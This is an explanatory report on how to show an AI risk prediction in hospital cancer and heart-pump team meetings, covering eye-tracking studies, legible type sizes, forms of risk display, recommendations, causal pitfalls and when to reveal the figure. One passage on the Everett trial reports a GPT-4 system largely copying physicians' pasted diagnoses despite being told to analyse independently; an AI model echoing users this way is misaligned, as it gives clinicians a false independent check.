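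Workload probably matters too. Wickens and colleagues used their model to simulate a pilot who must watch a new traffic display, and it predicted that the pilot would miss 52% of surprising events outside the cockpit. With an engine failure added, the predicted figure rose to 83%. These results are simulated, but they fit the general point that people take in less when they have more to do. The same prediction panel might do little harm early in the patient list but crowd out more of the discussion when the team is tired.

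### Where intensive-care doctors looked

The closest clinical evidence on gaze comes from a simulation experiment at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, they examined a mannequin, a paper chart and a vital-signs monitor, then chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen near the bed then showed a dose recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation, and they could change their doses. The researchers had made up the recommendations, four of which were safe and two dangerously high or low.

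*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to count physicians' fixations, the moments when the eye stops on one point, and obtained usable data for 19 physicians. The AI screen drew 37% more fixations when its advice was unsafe (962 on average) than when it was safe (704). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

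The physicians looked at the unsafe advice for longer than the safe advice because of its content alone, since both had the same format and screen and no colour or warning marked the unsafe advice. This supports a plain panel, but only if the team is sure to look at it. The physicians had to look, because the experiment included showing them the screen and then asking them questions about it, whereas nobody has to look in a meeting. The person presenting the case could achieve much of the same effect by reading the figure aloud. At four seconds a case, that would take just over two minutes in a meeting of 33 patients.

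Physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI areas and 12 times while looking at the patient, the chart and the monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have studied the AI screen less closely than the number of fixations suggests. After adjusting for the size of each object, the vital-signs monitor drew by far the most gaze, 12.5 times what would be expected by chance, compared with 6.5 times for the AI screen. The SEEV model would predict this, since the monitor changes constantly and matters at every moment.

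Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but a physician's rating of an explanation was not linked to how often they looked at it. A hospital that chooses between two layouts by asking clinicians which they prefer may therefore pick the one they look at less.

In the companion paper, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked all 38 physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

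They stopped about 63 of 76 unsafe recommendations and 44 of 152 safe ones. So about four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe, and about 13 unsafe ones would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague had stepped in. The unsafe doses were also easy to spot because the researchers made them extreme on purpose. A moderately wrong prediction would be harder to catch.

After unsafe advice, the physicians paid more attention to the screen that had surprised them, but they did not look at the chart or the monitor any more than after safe advice, though the evidence there could have shown whether the advice was sound. Some of them may have remembered that evidence well enough. Still, this is a good reason to put the two or three most important facts, such as kidney function for a surgical risk, right next to the prediction, where the team can see them without searching.

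Other people had little influence in this experiment. In one unsafe case per physician, a researcher playing a nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. The physician held firm in 95% of these exchanges, but two junior doctors gave way and accepted a recommendation they had wanted to stop. These results, from a single scripted nurse, may not apply to a meeting with a senior surgeon present.

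The experiment also does not show which screen position is best. The researchers suspected that people favour some corners, such as the top left, so they moved the four explanations between corners from case to case to cancel the effect of position. They did not report how large that effect was.

### How large the letters must be

Legibility depends on the angle that a letter covers at the eye, which specialists measure in minutes of arc. One minute is a sixtieth of a degree. The height a letter needs is

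height = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

A letter viewed from 8 metres must be about 46.5 mm high to cover 20 minutes of arc (2 × 8,000 mm × tan(10 minutes of arc)).

A letter height of 20 minutes of arc lies between the usual minimum and the comfortable size. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for control rooms, sets a minimum of 16 minutes, which is 39-point type on an ordinary monitor read from ten feet. *Human Factors Engineering of Computer Workstations* (2026), a draft standard for desk work from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, sets the same minimum for body text, but it gives 22 minutes or more as comfortable and specifies larger letters for warnings.

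The *DISCAS* calculators from AVIXA, the audiovisual industry's trade association, use a viewing ratio, which is the distance of the farthest viewer divided by the height of the image. For a viewer 8 m from an image 1.5 m high, the ratio is 5.3, and an AVIXA table gives a minimum letter height of 3% of the image height, or 45 mm. This is almost the same as the result of the 20-arcminute calculation.

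The next step is to convert millimetres into type size. A standard slide is 7.5 inches high, or 540 points, so on an image 1.5 m high each point becomes 2.8 mm. A capital letter is about 70% as tall as its type size, so 24-point type gives capitals about 47 mm high, which is just large enough at 8 m. A 10-point chart label gives capitals of about 19 mm, which people can read comfortably only up to 3.3 m away. Doing this calculation beforehand can help prevent an unreadable projection like Hospital A's.

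The HFES draft is stricter than it looks because it measures the height of a lower-case x, which is only about half the type size, rather than the height of a capital. By that measure, 24-point type at 8 m covers about 15 minutes of arc, just under the minimum, and comfortable reading would need about 35 points. Therefore, 24 points is the smallest size for short labels and numbers, and full sentences should be larger.

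The same calculation gives different results for other displays. Each row assumes a widescreen slide and a target of 20 minutes of arc for capital letters.

| Display | Reader's distance | Type size needed on the slide | A 10-point label is readable up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected image, 1.5 m high | 8 m | 24 points | 3.3 m |
| 60-inch screen | 8 m | 48 points | 1.7 m |
| 60-inch screen | 4 m | 24 points | 1.7 m |
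| Full-page A4 printout | 40 cm | 12 points | 34 cm |
| 14-inch laptop, slide fills the screen | 60 cm | 15–16 points | 39 cm |
| 14-inch laptop, slide shrunk to 70% by the meeting window | 60 cm | 22 points | 27 cm |

The picture on a 60-inch screen is only 75 cm high, half the height of the projected image, so a hospital that replaces a projector with one has to double the type size or halve the viewing distance. A slide designed for the back row of a projector room is large enough for remote participants, provided that it fills most of their window. The printout row is for one slide per page. With four slides per page, the letters shrink by half and the 10-point label becomes very hard to read.

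Text on a screen is harder to read from the side than from straight ahead at the same distance. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2008), an international standard for screens, requires text to stay legible up to at least 40 degrees from straight ahead. In a U-shaped room, someone sitting 3 m to the side of the screen's centre and 2.5 m in front of it sees it at about 50 degrees, and the letters look roughly a third narrower. A buyer should check that text is legible from the two end seats of the U as well as from the back row.

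Contrast matters as much as size. The HFES draft requires the bright parts of a display to be at least three times as bright as the dark parts under the room's lighting, and a projector in a sunny room may not achieve that. Older readers need more contrast (at 65, up to nearly three times as much as a young adult), and many senior physicians are in that age range. The display should never rely on colour alone, since 8% to 10% of men of European ancestry have trouble telling red from green. A panel that marks high risk in red and low risk in green should also show the words "high risk" and "low risk".

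These sizes leave little room for text. A widescreen slide is 960 points wide, so a corner panel a quarter of the slide's width and a third of its height measures 240 by 180 points. In 24-point type, the panel holds about six lines of 20 characters. On a 60-inch screen read from 8 m, where the type must be larger, it holds three lines of ten. The heart-pump chart, with its survival curve and list of likely causes of death, would not fit at a readable size in either case. A panel the whole room can read has space for a short title, one or two numbers and the date of the data.

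## What the panel should say: numbers, risk groups, recommendations and explanations

The panel has room for only a few short lines, so its designer has to pick one form of the prediction. Each form covers only some of a team's questions, which is partly why clinicians drew opposite conclusions from the same heart-pump survival curve.

### One patient in five forms

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, has cancer in the right side of her colon, and her surgeon proposes to remove that part of the bowel. A model trained on data from patients who had this operation estimates her risk of dying within a year of it at 20%. A panel could show this estimate in at least five ways.

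| Form | What the panel shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Mortality risk: 20%" | Over what period, after which treatment, counted from when, and how sure the estimate is |
| Count of similar patients | "Of 100 similar patients, 20 died" | The same questions, and what makes a patient similar |
| Risk group | "High risk" | The number, the cut-off, and what the risk is high compared with |
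| Survival curve | A line falling from 100% to 80% over 12 months | Which treatment, which starting day, and how sure the estimate is, unless the chart adds a band around the line |
| Recommended action | "Prepare for four weeks before surgery" | The size of the risk, and how much the action would lower it |

These entries come from reasoning about what each form omits, not from an experiment that set the five side by side.

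A few extra words supply most of the missing details. "Risk of death within a year of colon surgery: 20%" gives the period, the treatment and the starting point. A count can include the same details, as in "Of 100 similar patients who had this operation, 20 died within a year." A cardiologist preferred this form for the heart-pump chart, but someone has to choose which patients count as "similar". *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 43 published displays and interviews with 12 clinicians, four of whom warned that a badly chosen comparison group would bias the reader.

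Uncertainty is harder to show because there are two kinds. The 20% already reflects the uncertainty about whether this woman will be among those who die, but the estimate itself may also be off. If it rests on 100 similar patients, of whom 20 died, a standard 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If it rests on ten patients, of whom two died, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. A panel that prints only the percentage would look the same in both cases.

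Many of the displays Sheng's group reviewed put the model's confidence next to its prediction. One doctor interviewed liked this because colleagues also say how sure they are when they give an opinion. But if a panel shows "Risk 20%, confidence 80%", people may read the 80% as the chance of survival. A range in the same units, such as "20 in 100 (13 to 29)", avoids that mistake. The range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so the error can be larger if the model is poorly calibrated for the hospital's patients.

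People may also not know whether 20% is high, since it would be alarming for a routine colon operation but encouraging for a heart pump. Some displays mark the patient's position on a chart of everyone's predictions. On a small panel, a line such as "Usual here: 6 in 100" gives much the same context.

A risk group spares the reader this interpretation but may not make clear what to do. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, showed draft displays to emergency physicians, one of whom said of "medium risk", "is it recommended, or is it not?" Groups also lose information. With a cut-off at 15%, patients at 14% and 16% fall into different groups, while patients at 16% and 45% share one. Printing the number beside the group restores this information and takes only a few characters.

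A risk curve shows how the danger is spread over time. Two patients can have the same 20% risk of dying within a year, one because the operation may kill her in the first month and the other because heart disease threatens her steadily all year. A team might prepare them quite differently. A legible curve will not fit in a corner panel, so it belongs on a handout or a backup slide.

### Should the panel recommend anything?

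Researchers disagree about whether the panel should make recommendations. Some want software to gather and arrange the evidence and leave the conclusion to clinicians, who would then keep control and be less likely to accept a wrong answer without checking it. The main argument for recommendations is that they save effort, since a team with two and a half minutes per patient may not have time to turn the evidence into a plan.

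Mastrianni's group tested both approaches on 35 clinicians with trauma training from six American health systems. Each clinician heard 12 spoken reports on injured patients and had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide on treatments, including blood transfusion and brain surgery. Three cases came with no support. In three more, a display gathered the findings as the speaker reported them. In the other six, the display also gave a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments once the report had ended. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

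Clinicians made more correct decisions with the information and recommendations than with no support, and took no longer. Information alone brought no clear improvement. But the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment cannot show that adding the recommendation helped. Some participants used the recommendation to check their own decision, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

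Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their tool finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, compares twelve combinations of fluid treatment and drugs that raise blood pressure, and recommends the one with the lowest death rate among the similar patients who received it. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treating doctors' decisions. In three of the four kinds of complex case examined, the estimates slightly favoured the doctors, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers used six complex cases in their experiment because the tool was least reliable in the cases where doctors most wanted help.

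Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical-care physicians each worked alone online through four to six of these cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments per case. Each physician received one randomly assigned kind of advice, except in one case, where they received none. Beforehand, five experienced intensive-care physicians, who did not see the tool's output, had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, which is not far from the time a cancer team spends on each patient in a meeting.

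| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no AI, though the nine-point gain from a single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077; the usual threshold is 0.05) and may be real. In the originally planned analysis, which compared the full 1-to-7 ratings, the advantage of a recommendation over options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049).

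The contrast between 56.3% and 31.8% is striking because the recommended treatment was usually not the best one, yet physicians who saw it did no worse than unaided colleagues and perhaps better. The researchers attribute this to physicians adapting the advice. They moved towards the recommended plan but stopped one step away, for instance by accepting the fluid and changing the drug. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a plan one step away from it, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. When the advice was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Among physicians who received poor advice, those who chose a neighbouring plan were far more likely to be right than those who chose something quite different.

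In one case, the share of physicians choosing a conditional plan, which adds the drug only if the patient needs it, rose by 24 percentage points. The tool could not have suggested such a plan, because its list contained none. A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them look at the patient again, and one felt that somebody was judging the decision.

But physicians also copied the tool's advice. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data, to explain the main result, so adaptation is a plausible explanation that still needs its own test.

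The two gentler formats did not protect physicians from bad advice, although the researchers had expected them to. Physicians who saw several options could not tell good lists from poor ones, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Twenty-three of those who saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do. When the tool wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

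Clinicians can adapt a recommendation only when there are intermediate options. Decisions about fluids and drugs offer many, but the decision to implant a heart pump offers few. Cancer teams are somewhere between the two, since they can choose a smaller operation or postpone surgery while the patient builds up strength. Showing a recommendation in a meeting is probably safest where intermediate options exist.

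### How single items steer a decision

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a smaller study, looked more closely at how each item on a display affects thinking. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues followed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Each doctor had an AI display for three of the cases. The displays combined eight kinds of item, such as a risk score, a recommended plan, or what other doctors had done for similar patients.

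Doctors were more likely to consider a treatment when the display mentioned it. For a man in his seventies with worsening breathing, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. Nine of those 12 prescribed them. A panel that lists treatment options can therefore influence doctors' decisions even if it doesn't rank the options.

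Doctors who learned that few colleagues had taken a certain step sometimes dropped their plan to take it. A middling risk score encouraged doctors to try a small dose and see how the patient responded. Four of the five doctors who saw a patient's unusual features, including a history of heart-valve disease, went back to check her heart function. A list of the features she shared with similar patients had no visible effect. Only five or six doctors saw each display for each case, so these patterns need testing before they can be treated as effects.

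Doctors also disagreed about which outcome a tool should forecast. One chose death because nothing else matters if the patient does not live. Another was mainly concerned with getting patients off blood-pressure drugs. Even a good forecast will look like clutter if nobody is discussing the outcome it predicts. The same issue arises in cancer meetings, where the team cannot learn from a forecast of one-year mortality whether the patient will be able to live at home afterwards.

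This evidence only slightly favours showing a team meeting one clear message rather than several options, because all these experiments tested clinicians on their own. If that message is a treatment recommendation, the tool must also be able to compare treatments. A model that only predicts death after surgery provides no basis for recommending for or against the operation.

### A predictor is not always a cause

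Like the heart-pump clinicians, one participant in the simulated meetings in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* wanted to know which risks the team could change, such as anaemia or low weight. In the sepsis experiment, 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice, and no request was more common.

Most tools explain a prediction with feature attributions, usually a row of bars showing how far each recorded fact raised or lowered it. The bars describe the model's arithmetic, but they do not show what would happen if somebody treated the patient's anaemia. Some invented figures for 400 patients with colon cancer illustrate the difference.

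| | Low haemoglobin (anaemia) | Normal haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tumour | 150 patients, 36 deaths (24%) | 50 patients, 12 deaths (24%) |
| Early tumour | 50 patients, 2 deaths (4%) | 150 patients, 6 deaths (4%) |
| All patients | 200 patients, 38 deaths (19%) | 200 patients, 18 deaths (9%) |

Suppose anaemia is more common in patients with advanced tumours but makes no difference to survival among patients at the same stage. A model without data on stage would learn that anaemia doubles the risk of death. Its predictions would be sound, and its explanation chart would show a long bar for haemoglobin, but a blood transfusion would save nobody. Real anaemia may well do harm of its own. The bar would look the same in either case, so it can't show whether treating anaemia would help.

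A risk factor can even point the team away from the right treatment. In one of the simulated meetings, the model AID-SURG placed a woman in its highest risk group, partly because of her low haemoglobin and poor fitness. Her bleeding tumour had probably caused both, so the operation that looked too dangerous would also stop the bleeding.

Comparisons between treatments can mislead for a similar reason. An example panel from the sepsis experiment recommended stopping fluids and withdrawing all blood-pressure drugs, because this plan "was associated with the lowest risk of mortality". In the think-aloud study, the tool favoured giving neither treatment to two of the four patients, and many doctors disagreed. One likely reason for these recommendations is that doctors withdraw the treatments from patients who are already recovering, so patients without them die less often. The phrase "was associated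 with" implies that the plan may not have caused the lower risk, but few people reading a slide in a hurry will notice this.

The panel should show separate forecasts for different treatments only if they come from randomised trials or from an analysis that corrects for who received which treatment. Otherwise it should show only one forecast. AID-SURG, for example, forecasts deaths among people who have had surgery, so it cannot estimate what would happen to someone who does not have it. A second model could learn from patients who were not operated on, but surgeons had judged many of them too frail for surgery, so comparing the two forecasts would make surgery look better than it is.

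A hospital that wants to show the reasons for a prediction can use two separate lists: "Main reasons for this estimate", which comes from the model, and "What may lower the risk", which clinicians write from trials and guidelines. Interactive sliders, which show how the prediction changes when the user alters one value, blur this distinction, because raising the haemoglobin on the screen and watching the risk fall looks like a treatment working. In Sheng's interviews, two senior kidney specialists warned that readers need some knowledge of AI to interpret charts of this kind, which is a good reason to leave them out of a three-minute discussion.

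### Explanations that readers can check

Another kind of explanation tells clinicians where to look so that they can judge the advice for themselves. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested one with 56 medical students, residents and senior doctors. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, with an AI recommendation for every image. The researchers had deliberately made six of the recommendations wrong.

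Half of the participants could click "View evidence" to open a short card naming the part of the image to inspect and the signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no second verdict, confidence score or coloured overlay. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often participants looked back and forth between the AI's recommendation and the X-ray.

When the AI was wrong, participants with the card switched between the two an average of 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. On 31.0% of these images, they accepted the wrong advice without opening the card or zooming in, compared with 37.5% for those without the card.

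The effect on the answers was small. Participants whose card told them exactly where to look rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those without a card. The researchers do not count this difference of nine answers out of 168 as an improvement in diagnosis. The card seems to have prompted checking, but checking did not reliably lead to the right answer, and more looking back and forth can also be a sign of confusion.

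A team can check a forecast of death after surgery by looking at the facts that went into it, since there is no image region to inspect. If the panel or handout lists "Haemoglobin 4.3, kidney function normal, walks unaided", with dates, somebody in the room may know that the patient has had a transfusion since, or has not walked for a month. This can catch wrong and outdated inputs, including errors introduced by an AI-written case summary. It does not show whether the model weighed the facts correctly, which can only be tested by checking its calibration on the hospital's own patients.

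### A risk group with a plan attached

AID-SURG avoids much of the difficulty with causes because clinicians decided in advance what each risk group would receive. Rosen and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) developed the model on Danish registry data from 18,403 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer, checked it on 806 others, and then used it in the care of 194. The model predicts the risk of dying within a year of planned surgery intended to cure, and sorts patients into four groups.

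| Group | Predicted risk of death within a year |
|---|---|
| A | under 1% |
| B | 1–5% |
| C | 5–15% |
| D | over 15% |

Each group has its own package of care before and after the operation, and the packages become more intensive from A to D. They can include physical training, nutrition and home visits. The invented patient with a 20% risk would be in group D.

According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026), severe complications occurred in 19.1% of the patients who received the new care and 28.0% of a comparison group who received standard care. For medical complications, the figures were 23.7% and 37.3%. A University of Copenhagen press statement, *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025), describes this as 32–36% fewer patients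 with complications. Both are correct, but they give different impressions. A 32% relative reduction in severe complications means about nine fewer per 100 patients, or roughly 17 among the 194. A panel that shows the benefit of a treatment should give the numbers per 100, because a relative reduction sounds just as impressive when the original risk is tiny.

These results do not show that the model itself helped. The researchers compared patients before and after the change without randomising them, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed. Everyone in the new group also had both the prediction and the care packages. Training and better nutrition might have done as much good if surgeons had chosen the patients themselves. The study also did not test the prediction in a team discussion. Ugeskriftet, a Danish medical journal, reports that the group has planned a randomised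 trial, AIDPRO-CRC, to measure the effect more reliably. According to the trial's description on MedPath, the AI estimate will determine the care package in one arm and the surgeon's own risk assessment will determine it in the other. That design can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the packages.

Linking risk groups to preparation also limits the harm of a false disagreement. If the model wrongly puts a fit patient in group D, she does some unnecessary exercise and uses a physiotherapist's time, but she may lose her chance of a cure if the panel leads the team to wrongly decide against surgery. Some clinicians in the simulated meetings feared that a high-risk label would do this. The wording should therefore make clear that the risk group determines how to prepare the patient, not whether to offer surgery.

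Cut-offs make calibration more important. If a model overstates every risk by a third, a patient with a true risk of 12% appears as 16% and moves from group C to group D. If it understates risks by a third, a patient with a true risk of 20% appears as 13% and misses the most intensive care.

### A minimal panel

At 24-point type, a corner panel holds six lines of about 20 characters. For the invented patient, that is enough for the following.

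| Line on the panel | What it tells the team |
|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | The outcome and the period |
| of colon surgery: | The treatment, and the day from which the year runs |
| 20 in 100 (13 to 29) | The estimate and its range |
| Group D: prepare | The risk group and the agreed package of care |
| before operating | That the group calls for preparation, not for refusing surgery |
| Data: 2 December | The age of the facts behind the estimate |

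The two lines on preparation belong on the panel only if the hospital has agreed on the package in advance and can deliver it. Otherwise, a comparison such as "Usual here: 6 in 100" is a better use of the space. Someone also has to be able to overrule the instruction, since a patient with a bleeding tumour may not be able to wait.

Everything else can go on a handout or a backup slide. After their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues also suggest putting the most direct message first and making the detail available to those who want it. The detail should include the main facts the model used, with their dates, and the measures known to lower the risk. The team should review the evidence of the model's accuracy before the first meeting. Only three of the 19 physicians whom Mastrianni's group surveyed wanted that evidence on the display, but the heart-pump clinicians would hardly discuss a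 patient until they had it.

The panel also needs a rule for when to show no number. The interactive displays in the think-aloud study gave no recommendation for a plan that fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received. One doctor complained that the display "never really provided an answer", but an estimate from so few patients would have had a range too wide to guide a decision. In such cases the panel can show "No estimate: too few similar patients", which fits on three lines and lets the team know that the tool has nothing to add.

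## Showing the prediction before or after the team gives its opinion

The same six lines can affect a team differently depending on whether people read them before or after somebody proposes a treatment. The main reason is anchoring, in which the first opinion or number people encounter pulls their later judgement towards it. Someone who reads "20 in 100" before hearing about the patient tends to start from that figure and adjust it too little.

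*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants read background information and estimated a quantity. They saw a high or low number either before or after the information. The researchers scored how far each estimate had moved from that number towards the true value, with 0 for no movement and 1 for reaching the truth. The average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came after the information, so showing it later reduced its influence, but much of that influence remained. If a panel wrongly showed a risk of 45% for a patient whose real risk was 20%, those scores would correspond to estimates of about 32% and 28%.

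Time pressure seems to increase the influence of AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates from tissue samples with and without AI advice. On average, their aided estimates were about halfway between their unaided estimates and the AI's, and closer to the AI's when they were short of time.

A team that doesn't see the prediction can still anchor on whoever speaks first. In most cancer meetings that person is a surgeon or an oncologist, whose opinion may be harder to disregard than a number on a slide. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who read mammograms second, after either a colleague or an AI system. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of being right were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader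 (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

### Three orders on a meeting slide

| Order | How it runs on the slide | Who controls the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction first | The presenter opens the case with the panel, then shows the history and scans | The presenter, or whoever sent the slides round beforehand |
| Visible throughout | The panel sits in its usual place from the moment the slide appears | Nobody; each person looks when they like |
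| Revealed after a provisional plan | An empty box keeps the panel's place until someone has stated a plan, then a click fills it | The person at the computer |

When the prediction panel is visible throughout the discussion, team members see it at different times. People who read the slide while the presenter is still talking see the prediction before they hear the team's opinions, but people watching the scans may not see it until after the surgeon has proposed a plan, if at all.

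If the prediction is hidden at first, the team needs a fixed rule for revealing it, such as opening the panel in every case as soon as somebody has named a treatment. Someone other than the person proposing the plan should open it. If the team opens the panel only when it wants to, it may rarely do so. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same man. When AI advice was available on request, they asked for it in 26.5% of trials, although it was right 92.5% of the time. They followed it more often when they had asked for it, but they went without it in the other trials, so overall they did no better than when it was always shown. Surgeons may likewise feel no need to ask for a prediction in the cases where they most need a warning.

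Printouts must also leave out the prediction, or people will read it before the click that reveals it. Some decisions are too urgent for this delay, though a cancer or heart-pump meeting can usually wait a minute. Sheng and colleagues describe an eye-clinic system that hides its findings until the ophthalmologist has submitted an assessment, but three of the clinicians they interviewed wanted a high-risk sepsis warning immediately.

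### What happened when researchers compared the orders

Making people think or commit before they see advice is a form of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick judgement to prompt deliberate reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) brought the idea to wide attention in AI research. In that study, forcing reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but it mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) adds that forcing also made people rely less on correct advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the versions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

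An early experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists had a similar result. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

Later studies have made the case for committing to an opinion before seeing the prediction look weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct clinical comparison, a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. They worked through written cases one at a time, giving possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. One group saw a customised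 GPT-4's answer before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary references, and then saw the AI's answer with a summary of where the two agreed and differed.

| | Physicians before seeing the AI | AI as first opinion | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Cases | 146 | 108 | 146 |
| Mean time per case | – | 631 s | 688 s |
| Mean time, leaving out six physicians who did not follow the instructions | – | 631 s | 723 s |

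The 75% is the second-opinion group's score on its first answers, before seeing the AI's opinion. There was no separate group without AI. With AI, both groups scored clearly higher than 75%, and the three-point gap between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026). The second opinion improved these answers in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

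The 57-second difference in time was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). When the researchers left out the six physicians, all from the second-opinion group, the difference was 92 seconds (p = 0.016). They chose that analysis after the trial, and dropping people from only one group weakens a randomised comparison. If the same proportions held in a British cancer meeting, showing the prediction after the team's opinion would add about 13 to 21 seconds per case, or 7 to 12 minutes over 33 cases. The increase may be smaller, because teams already state a plan aloud.

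The order affected the AI as well. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their answers in with the case, although the AI was told to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had seen no physician's answer. A language model that reads the meeting notes can copy the team's opinion, unlike a risk model that reads only age, tumour stage and blood results. A hospital using a language model should therefore generate its output before anybody writes a proposed plan into the record.

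Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared two similar workflows on 82 rare hormone disorders. Their system, PULSE, combines a medical language model with a search of the research literature. In the serial workflow, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed the AI's answer. In the concurrent workflow, three other junior specialists and three residents had the answer from the start.

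Accuracy was similar in the serial and concurrent groups. Depending on the doctor, the main diagnosis was right in 47.6% to 56.1% of cases in the serial group and 45.1% to 62.2% in the concurrent group. PULSE alone was right in 57.3% of cases, and unaided junior specialists were right in 34.6% on average.

The two groups differed more in how closely their results matched the AI's. The correlation between doctor and AI, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 in serial work and from 0.29 to 0.75 in concurrent work. This means doctor and AI were both right or both wrong in about 85% to 94% of serial cases and 63% to 88% of concurrent ones.

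Anchoring alone would have made the concurrent group agree with the AI more, not less, because they saw its answer before forming a view. Doctors who have written down a diagnosis and then see a different one have to choose between them, and Huang and colleagues think this brings the doctors' and the AI's answers closer together. The doctors who had the AI throughout may have used it as one more source. However, each group had different doctors, who were not randomly assigned, so the difference in agreement may reflect the individuals. The concurrent doctors' independence also led to errors. They were right when the AI was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, but wrong when it was right in 7.3% to 24.4%.

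Order also made little difference to how often radiologists followed bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding, and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after making their own reading. Heatmaps showing which part of the image the AI relied on halved both figures. Pesapane's group still recommend that radiologists first read the images unaided and record their judgement. The record at least lets a department find cases where a radiologist gave up a correct judgement.

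Pooled results do not favour having clinicians give their opinion before seeing the prediction either. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, as summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one followed the other. For lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports that radiologists took 77.5 seconds longer per case when they checked the AI's marks after their own reading, and 11.4 seconds less when they saw the marks from the start. Neither difference was statistically significant.

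The tool's accuracy probably matters more than when people see its prediction. In the Everett trial and the PULSE study, the AI was more accurate than most of the doctors, so seeing its prediction early did little harm. In the mammography experiment, the AI was wrong far more often than a tool in routine use would be. A hospital whose risk model is no better than its team has more reason to have the team give its opinion before seeing the prediction.

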